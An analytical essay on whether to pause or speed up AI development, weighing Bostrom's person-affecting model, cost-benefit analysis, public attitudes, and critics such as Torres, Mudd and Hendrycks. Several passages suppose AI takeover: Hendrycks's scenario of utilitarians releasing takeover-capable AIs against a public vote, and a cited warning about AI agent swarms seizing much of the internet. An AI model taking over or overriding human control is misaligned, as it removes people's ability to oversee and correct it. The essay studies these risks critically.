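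One of Bostrom's results could help pause advocates. If narrower AI systems or ordinary medical research led to treatments that slowed age-related decline by 90%, waiting 50 years for safer AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now. Governments that wanted a long pause could make it much less harmful by funding research on ageing. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he agrees that it could change the best launch date considerably.

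### The same philosopher in 2003

*Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom's 2003 paper, ranked safety above speed. His 2026 paper cites that result as showing that very long delays can be best from an impersonal point of view, which counts all the people who might ever live. He does not withdraw the result, though the 2026 paper can look like a change of mind.

When critics asked about his choice of view, Bostrom said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it might deserve some seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where delegates represent different ethical theories, and he wanted to know how that view's delegates would vote. In several earlier papers, he had already worked out what the impersonal view implies.

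The two views recommend very different waits in the same example. Suppose launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and this risk falls by 5% of its current level each year. Bostrom's figures for mortality imply that people who care only about their own life expectancy should wait about nine years and launch when the risk is 32%. Damon Binder's rule for timing a launch implies that someone who cares only about the long-run future should wait about 50 years, until the risk is below 4%, if other dangers have a 0.2% chance each year of destroying civilisation.

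### What people want besides a longer life

Few people are as single-minded as either of these. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, Jan Kulveit pointed out that ordinary people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that love for one's children is a reason to wait and love for elderly parents is a reason to hurry, so the two may roughly cancel out. He agreed that some people don't want the world to end and said he had deferred that concern to a separate analysis of existential risk.

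That leaves a large gap, because the wish for humanity to survive has no obvious counterpart on the other side. Another commenter showed how much difference this wish could make by recalculating Bostrom's waiting times for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, purely selfish people do best to wait eight months, and they can expect to live 1,120 years. If they accept 1,008 years instead, they can wait 11 years. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy delayed every launch in Bostrom's basic table by at least four years, and giving up half delayed every launch by at least 28.

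The same commenter compared two options. The first has a 97% chance of killing everybody and a 3% chance of letting everybody live for 1,400 years. The second is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the rest live for 1,400 years. In Bostrom's simplest model these are equally good. Almost everyone would be horrified by the second, yet the first seems worse in one way, since it will probably leave nobody to have children or remember the dead. Bostrom replied that there may be a moral difference between killing people by lottery and allowing technology to advance, and that the lottery has a very unequal outcome. Both points are fair, but neither explains why it matters whether anyone survives.

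People may care less about this than the commenters assumed. A sceptic in the same discussion cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked in the most straightforward way. But people could be willing to give up some of their own life expectancy to prevent extinction without considering it uniquely bad.

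The mathematician Olle Häggström objects more strongly in *Full speed ahead!*, which he wrote at 58, fearing that AI might kill him before he turned 65. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a convenient defence, because Bostrom can tell anyone alarmed by the conclusions that those conclusions merely follow from the person-affecting view. He holds Bostrom responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving the one about future generations for a later date that may never come.

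Häggström also doubts that the model reflects what people want even for themselves. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000. He doesn't cite a survey, so this is a guess. But if he is right, launching anyway because a long life would be good for people is paternalistic, and few of them would want that when the risk is as high as 95%.

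Häggström's main complaint is that Bostrom never mentions consent. He accepts that waiting for everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. This argument doesn't depend on the interests of future people. A patient may refuse an operation that would increase her life expectancy, and if 95 out of 100 people refuse, a surgeon can't go ahead just because the other five want it. Opponents of a pause could reply that nobody has asked the dying whether they consent to wait. But making the dying wait by stopping a company from risking everyone's life is different from imposing that risk on everyone.

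Developers may act on selfish calculations whether or not anyone approves of them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He warned that selfish people who want to survive should accept even larger risks, and that spreading safety techniques might therefore not always make the world safer. For example, an ageing billionaire who would not launch AGI at a 40% risk might do so once researchers had cut the risk to 20%, while a longtermist would want him to wait until they had halved it several more times.

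### Economic growth against extinction

The economist Chad Jones asked a related question about wealth in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). In Bostrom's summary, a utilitarian planner can use AI to speed up economic growth, but running it carries a constant yearly risk of extinction, and the planner has to choose how long to run it. The answer depends heavily on how quickly additional consumption loses value as people become richer.

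Suppose, for example, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and that people value a year of life at six times their annual consumption. Running the AI for a year then gains 10% of a year's consumption and loses an expected 6% (1% of six years' consumption), so the risk is worth taking at first. But as people grow richer, consumption matters less to them and being alive matters more. Once they value a year of life at ten times their annual consumption, the expected loss equals the gain, and the planner should switch the AI off.

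If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, the planner should stop after 40 years, when people are about 55 times as rich and the total risk that everyone dies has reached one in three. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, so that a person who is twice as rich gains only a quarter as much from an additional dollar, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is about 4%.

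Jones also found that the planner should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality. Someone who has plenty might not risk her life for a third car, but she might for another 40 years of life. If AI would double everyone's remaining years, people who wanted to maximise their life expectancy would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction, however little they cared about money.

The number of future people makes no difference to the growth example. If humanity lasts a thousand times longer, extinction destroys a thousand times as much, but a thousand times as many people also enjoy the higher consumption. The gains grow along with the losses because AI is the planner's only way to make anyone richer, so switching it off leaves consumption where it is forever. If growth could resume later with safer AI, a longer future would again be a reason for caution.

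### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Governments already have a method, standard cost-benefit analysis, for deciding how much to pay to prevent deaths. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023), argue that this method justifies spending much more than governments do now to prevent nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters. They think a democracy can't base its policy on the longtermist argument, because that argument implies reducing existential risk even if the present generation must make extreme sacrifices. They expect that voters would accept a policy based on cost-benefit analysis, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

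A small reduction in extinction risk can be worth trillions of dollars even if the American government gives no weight to foreigners or future generations. Its agencies value each death prevented at roughly ten million dollars. A programme that lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 of the country's 340 million people in expectation, which is worth 3.4 trillion dollars at that rate.

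A pause is harder to assess than a spending programme because it may lead to deaths as well as cost money. About three million Americans die each year. If superintelligence would have prevented all these deaths, a one-year delay costs 30 trillion dollars, as much as adding 0.9 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The dollar value of a life cancels out because it is on both sides of the comparison. The result is the threshold in lives again, slightly higher because Americans are older than the world average. If officials thought AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths in its first year, the pause would need to cut the risk by only about 0.1 percentage points to make up for them.

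Shulman and Thornley's argument is therefore strongest for measures that don't delay anything, such as safety research, tests of new models, and the inspectors and equipment that a later pause would need. A government can justify paying for these with the same cost-benefit analysis it uses for road safety.

### When present interests are enough

Pause advocates who think AI will almost certainly kill everyone don't need to appeal to the cosmic future. If the risk is 95%, a delay would be worthwhile even if half the people alive today died during it, provided it brought the risk below 90%. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can also support a one-year pause for the sake of people alive today, if she expects it to cut the risk by a full percentage point. But she can't justify a 30-year pause that way, because more people alive today would die during it than AI would be expected to kill. To justify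 a pause that long, or one that lasts until the risk is one in a thousand, she has to care about what happens after everyone now alive has died.

A person can care whether humanity continues without accepting that the stakes are astronomical. A grandmother might gladly give up ten years of her life so that humanity can continue, and feel the same whether it will have ten billion more members or 10³⁰. Her attachment could justify a pause of several years or even decades, as the recalculation of Bostrom's table suggests, without requiring her to sacrifice everyone alive today for a one-in-ten-billion improvement.

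Accelerationists have even less reason to appeal to the cosmic future. If the risk from AI is below 0.75%, or if a pause wouldn't reduce it, the interests of people alive today are reason enough to go ahead. Barnett argues in *The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* that an AI civilisation might be just as valuable as ours. If that's right, the effects on people alive today are again enough to decide the question. Appealing to a vast human future only weakens the accelerationists' best argument, which is that delay causes deaths.

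Even the argument that a pause might become permanent is stronger without the cosmic future. To someone who will be dead in 80 years, a halt that lasts a century is as bad as one that never ends. Suppose a one-year pause would halve a 10% risk, but might turn into a halt that outlasts everyone now alive. If only their lives count, an accelerationist should oppose the pause when the chance of such a halt is above about 4.5%. If he counts the cosmic future, the threshold is about 5%, but he has to show that the halt would last forever, since even a thousand-year delay loses almost nothing on a cosmic scale.

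## How talk of cosmic stakes affects debate and decisions

People can argue for or against most pauses without mentioning the cosmic future. Critics worry that bringing it up distorts the debate by distracting people from present harms or making those alive today look expendable. How worried we should be depends on how often people talk this way and how this affects listeners.

### How often people appeal to the far future

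*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, a long-form interview show about science and technology, have said about the risks of AI. In the first version of the study, GPT-4.1 split each interview into topics. DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then separately summarised the guest's views and broke them down into conclusions and their premises, and GPT-4.1 compared the results and wrote the final version. The models also added premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had left out. All three models agreed at least 75% of the time, although they could all have made the same mistake about a guest's views.

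A revision from September 2026 covers episodes 1 to 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 of them about existential risk. It sorts the optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk into 70 types, comprising 216 chains of reasoning. The most common type, with 14 chains, is the argument that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate humanity. The most common optimistic type, with ten, is the argument that nobody has a credible way to build superintelligence soon.

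Truong and colleagues have no category for the far future, but a rough count from their list gives 11 chains, or about 5%, that concern it. In four, AI carries life from Earth into space even if biological humans die, and in two more it spreads copies of life to other planets as insurance. Three include the claim that the end of all consciousness would destroy everything of value, and two include the claim that machines will outlast humans over cosmic time. A looser count, which also includes arguments about settling Mars, resisting entropy and the values of distant descendants, gives 18 chains, or 8%. None of the 70 summaries multiplies a number of future lives by a probability, as Bostrom does.

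The guests are not typical of the public. In the first version of the study, academics and technology executives made up more than 60% of those who discussed AI risk, and 88% were men. But the low count is still informative, because the interviews run two or three hours and the host likes philosophy, so guests have ample opportunity to raise cosmic stakes.

It may still understate how much the guests care about the far future. In the first version, the guests left more than 90% of their moral premises unstated. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible because of the lost galaxies may say only that it would be terrible, and nothing in that statement would lead the models to add the reason.

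For each pair of opposing conclusions, the models also searched for the earliest premises on which optimists and pessimists disagreed. Among roughly 7,500 disagreeing pairs in the revised version, the first conflict was about causes in 40% of cases, forecasts in 26%, facts in 19%, values in 11% and definitions in 4%. Values accounted for only 1% in the first version, so their exact share depends on the sample and on how the models sort premises. Both versions suggest that disagreements about extinction from AI are mostly about what will happen, as we would expect if both sides value the future about equally.

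Public appeals for caution also tend to cite nearer dangers. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter of October 2025, calls for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The letter lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to national security risks and possible extinction. It does not mention settling space or the number of people who might one day live.

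Other warnings concern the coming months or years. In his September 2026 essay, Amodei worried, among other things, that a swarm of AI agents might take over much of the internet within six to 12 months, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

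We can't infer from such statements what their authors care about most. An open letter needs signatures from people with different moral views, so its drafters have good reason to leave out contested philosophy. A longtermist could sign the Statement on Superintelligence out of concern for people who might one day live in other galaxies, while a parent could sign it out of concern for her children.

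### How people react

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether people think about the far future when they judge how bad extinction would be, in a series of experiments with 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States. Participants considered three outcomes from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. They had to say whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third.

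Anyone who counts the cosmic future should say that the difference between a catastrophe with survivors and human extinction is bigger than the difference between no catastrophe and one with survivors, because survivors could rebuild. Only 23% of British participants who read the basic version gave that answer. The figure rose to 47% when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them, which suggests that the immediate deaths had been taking up most of their attention. It was about half when the researchers asked people to consider the long-run consequences, and 77% when they described a very long future that would be better than the present in every way.

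The increase from about half to 77% came from making the future better, not from adding more people to it. This is awkward for accelerationists who describe a wonderful future to win support for speed, because the same description may make listeners think extinction would be worse. However, the participants judged how bad various outcomes would be and didn't have to choose between a fast route to utopia and a safer, slower one, so their answers don't show whether they would support a pause.

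Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of AI doom draws attention away from problems such as bias and misinformation. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, people read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

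These results are good evidence against a simple version of the complaint, in which a person has a fixed amount of worry and devotes all of it to extinction. They are weaker evidence about institutions, because a newspaper has only one front page and a legislature has time for only so many bills. The experiments also did not cover Harford's version of the complaint, which is that AI distracts people from other dangers, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

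### Whether both camps share one vision

Émile Torres, a philosopher and longtime critic of longtermism, thinks accelerationists and longtermists are having a "family dispute". In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres imagines a five-foot-square map of ideologies on which the two are an inch apart and AI ethics is three feet from both.

Torres has many quotations to support this. MacAskill has written that if future people are well off, a civilisation twice as large is twice as good. The e/acc founder Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff, wants humanity to spread between the stars. Both worry about technological stagnation, and many people in both camps would be content for our descendants to have metal and plastic bodies. Even Verdon wants to minimise existential risk, although he means risk to life in general and thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe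 is near zero.

Torres also describes how longtermists and effective accelerationists (e/acc) differ. Longtermists want to maximise value, which may mean happy experiences, while accelerationists want to maximise civilisation's energy use. Longtermists look to governments to make AI safe, while accelerationists expect good AIs to keep bad ones in check. Their main disagreement is over whether AI is likely to kill everyone.

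That last difference may be a small difference in ideals, but it is enough to decide whether to pause. Torres shows that two groups have similar hopes for the distant future, but this does not settle which of them is right about AI.

Torres argues more convincingly that the two groups can make their shared hopes look like the only ones available. If every argument in a hearing is about the fastest or safest way to fill the galaxy, nobody may ask whether the public wants to fill it. Asking this doesn't require deciding that future people don't matter, since someone might care a great deal about the next thousand generations and still prefer them to live on Earth.

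Mudd, writing in Prospect, is more struck by how differently people imagine the end of the world. Some see it as a possible passage to something greater. They find the present order limited and frustrating, and imagine superintelligence, space and perhaps immortality beyond it, so they think the greatest danger may be moving too slowly. Mudd places Andreessen's manifesto in this group. Others draw their moral imagination from the catastrophes of the twentieth century. They distrust any vision so magnificent that living people start to look expendable, and Mudd connects this with Hannah Arendt's writing on how totalitarian movements made human beings superfluous.

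Mudd also borrows the idea of a "Promethean gap" from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima. Anders thought people had become able to produce far more than they could imagine. We can picture one dead child, but we see a thousand only as a statistic, and nobody can photograph human extinction. Mudd thinks this puts warnings about AI at a disadvantage, because loss of control is abstract while AI's promoters describe its benefits in vivid detail.

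Schubert and colleagues' results partly support Anders. Most participants seem to have pictured the deaths and overlooked the future that would be lost. But this finding is also the strongest reply to Mudd. If we can't imagine extinction properly, we can't imagine the people it would prevent from living. Their absence from our minds is no evidence that they don't matter, and Bostrom's sums are a clumsy way to take account of them.

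Mudd's warning applies to people who want a pause as well as to those who want to go faster, because a long halt might also mean that particular people die for the sake of a magnificent future. Mudd doesn't rule out bold risks, but holds that an imagined future can't by itself justify treating anyone as expendable. This is a good objection to a pause advocate who would let everyone now alive die for an improvement of one in ten billion. It has less force against one who wants a year's delay because AI might kill those same people.

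A related charge is that grand visions benefit companies. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) contrasts ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints, with "deep hype", which promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Since nobody can check the promise, it can keep attracting money for years. It also makes regulation look petty and investors look like guardians of humanity's destiny.

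Promises about the distant future are harder to check than Amodei's warning, which we can judge by September 2027. But the paper is theoretical. It interprets what technology leaders have said and doesn't measure how much investment comes from their cosmic promises rather than from the expectation that businesses will buy the software. Pause advocates also use the far future to argue for more regulation, so appeals to it don't always serve investors.

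### What utilitarians at AI companies might do

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes a more serious accusation. He argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs:

1. Total utilitarians want as much wellbeing as possible and don't mind who has it.
2. Conscious AIs might get more pleasure out of each watt of power than humans do, and there could be far more of them.
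3. So a utilitarian who had to choose between human survival and a universe of blissful AIs would choose the AIs.
4. Many people who influence AI development are utilitarians or lean that way.
5. So they may one day gamble with human survival in a way that most people would reject.

In one hypothetical scenario, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who think this sacrifices too much future happiness might then release AIs capable of taking over, knowing that humanity may not survive.

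The third step follows from the theory if the utilitarian is sure of the facts. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom discuss a compromise that gives digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans 0.01%. If value is proportional to resources and the whole future is worth 10²⁶ dollars, the human share is worth 10²² dollars, more than a million times the 8 × 10¹⁵ dollars at which we valued everyone now alive. A strict utilitarian who knew that the AIs would be happy and would make better use of that share should let them have it too.

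But nobody knows whether AIs would be happy. If keeping humans around made it even 0.01 percentage points more likely that the universe would contain happiness, that would justify the share of it set aside for humans. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, a forum discussion of the essay, one commenter notes that a utilitarian may doubt that AIs can feel anything, or may fear that they would suffer. Another says that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue some arbitrary goal, not wellbeing, so someone who wants a blissful AI civilisation has to solve alignment first. A third replies that an AI might seek its own wellbeing and still wipe us out. Utilitarians therefore have strong reasons to protect humanity now, but Hendrycks is right that these reasons could disappear if they became confident enough about AI minds.

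Hendrycks's evidence about actual people is much weaker than his argument about the theory. He relies on estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because it would be fitter to survive. These are one person's estimates, and the essay doesn't explain how Critch reached them. Hendrycks also lists personal ties between leading figures at Anthropic and effective altruism, including a shared house and two marriages, one of them now over. These ties don't show what anyone would do with a dangerous model.

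The quotations also require careful reading. Richard Sutton has said that human extinction would be OK if we were really holding the universe back, but Hendrycks counts him as an accelerationist, not a utilitarian. Tom Davidson of Forethought wrote that a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover, but, as Hendrycks acknowledges, he was comparing AI with a single human ruler. Hendrycks also concedes that perhaps none of the company employees he names would endorse extinction. He doesn't identify any model that a company trained or released for the sake of future AI happiness.

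Total utilitarianism can recommend replacing humans under some assumptions, and some prominent people have said publicly that they could accept our replacement. But whether anyone at an AI company would risk extinction for this reason is speculation. One person in the forum discussion says that effective altruists seem, if anything, obsessed with preventing extinction.

More ordinary motives could lead to the same gamble. Mudd mentions money, geopolitical rivalry and the belief that less responsible companies will carry on. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), compares technology executives to bankers before the 2008 crash, who gambled with other people's lives more than their own. She suspects that some executives feel safer than they are because they have fortunes and bunkers. This is also a guess about what people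 privately think, but her main point holds without it. Most of the people who bear the risk from AI don't decide how much of it to take, and that is true whatever either group believes about cosmic stakes.

Hendrycks wants the American government to block the influence of utilitarians once AI can do more of the research itself. That would mean judging researchers by their moral philosophy instead of their conduct. His alternative, "Eigenism", gives more weight to the wellbeing of those we are more closely connected to. Critics in the forum discussion object that he rejects impartiality mainly because he dislikes its implications, and that slave owners could have rejected it for the same reason. One critic reads the theory's figures as giving a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

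### False precision and missing generations

Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental doom, distrust "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophe. They want people to examine how a disaster would happen and what assumptions produced the numbers in such claims. They cite a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. RAND ruled out extinction by nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads, but thought an AI might secretly produce enough greenhouse gas to kill everyone. The writers ask why an AI that could secretly take over that much industry couldn't make more warheads.

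Estimates of the overall risk vary widely. The Irish Times reports that nine forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills most of humanity by 2200. In another study, 89 superforecasters (people with unusually good records of prediction) and other experts gave a 0.38% chance that AI causes extinction by the end of the century. The groups forecast different events over different periods, but this can hardly explain all of the eightyfold difference. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate.

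According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, estimates of existential risk from AI make vague intuitions look rigorous, even though the forecasters don't intend to mislead anyone. Unlike most forecasts that governments use, these estimates don't come from a validated method. *We’re all going to die?* says more mildly that a percentage is fine if everyone understands that it expresses somebody's confidence, unlike the odds in a lottery.

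False precision may do less harm when the stakes are astronomical than when they are limited to people now alive. Suppose 0.38% and 30.5% are rival estimates of the risk of launching superintelligence today. Someone who counts only people now alive needs to know which is closer to the truth, because a one-year delay can't be worthwhile at the lower figure but may be at the higher one. Someone who counts the cosmic future could support the delay at either figure, but still needs to know whether it would reduce the risk at all.

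Homeland Security News Wire objects that once extinction appears on one side of a calculation, almost any loss on the other side becomes tolerable, and that the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability. This is a fair criticism of anyone who goes straight from "AI could end everything" to "so we must pause". It has less force against someone who has also estimated the chance that a pause ends in disaster.

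The same article gives an example of people handling such a possibility well. In 1942, scientists working on the atomic bomb wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the reactions couldn't release energy faster than the air would lose it. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945. The thought of killing everyone had made the scientists more careful about the evidence. But AI researchers would find it hard to follow their example, because they have no equations that predict what a superintelligence would want.

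One partial remedy is to forecast smaller disasters as well. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Forecasters who are wrong about the smaller losses will find out, and may then revise their views on the larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI kills around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. But forecasters who are right about fraud and hacking might still be wrong about extinction, which could happen in a completely different way.

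The Breakthrough Journal writers also think the debate pays too much attention to extinction and too little to plausible catastrophes. They say a nuclear war that AI helped to start would be unthinkable even if some people survived. They are right that governments should try to prevent such a war, but the distinction between catastrophe and extinction sometimes matters when governments must choose which risks to reduce. Suppose a regulator can eliminate either a 1% chance of a war that kills half of the world's eight billion people or a 0.4% chance of extinction. The war risk amounts to 40 million expected deaths and the extinction risk to 32 million, so a regulator who counts only present lives should eliminate the war risk. If she gives even modest weight to future generations, she should eliminate the extinction risk instead.

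Leaving future generations out of the calculation to avoid speculation still gives them a value of zero, which is as much a moral judgement as giving them a value of 10²⁶ dollars. AI as Normal Technology appeals to the principle that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Reasonable people can certainly reject the belief that the stakes are astronomical, but they can also reject the belief that future generations count for nothing, as governments already do when they require nuclear waste to stay sealed for thousands of years.
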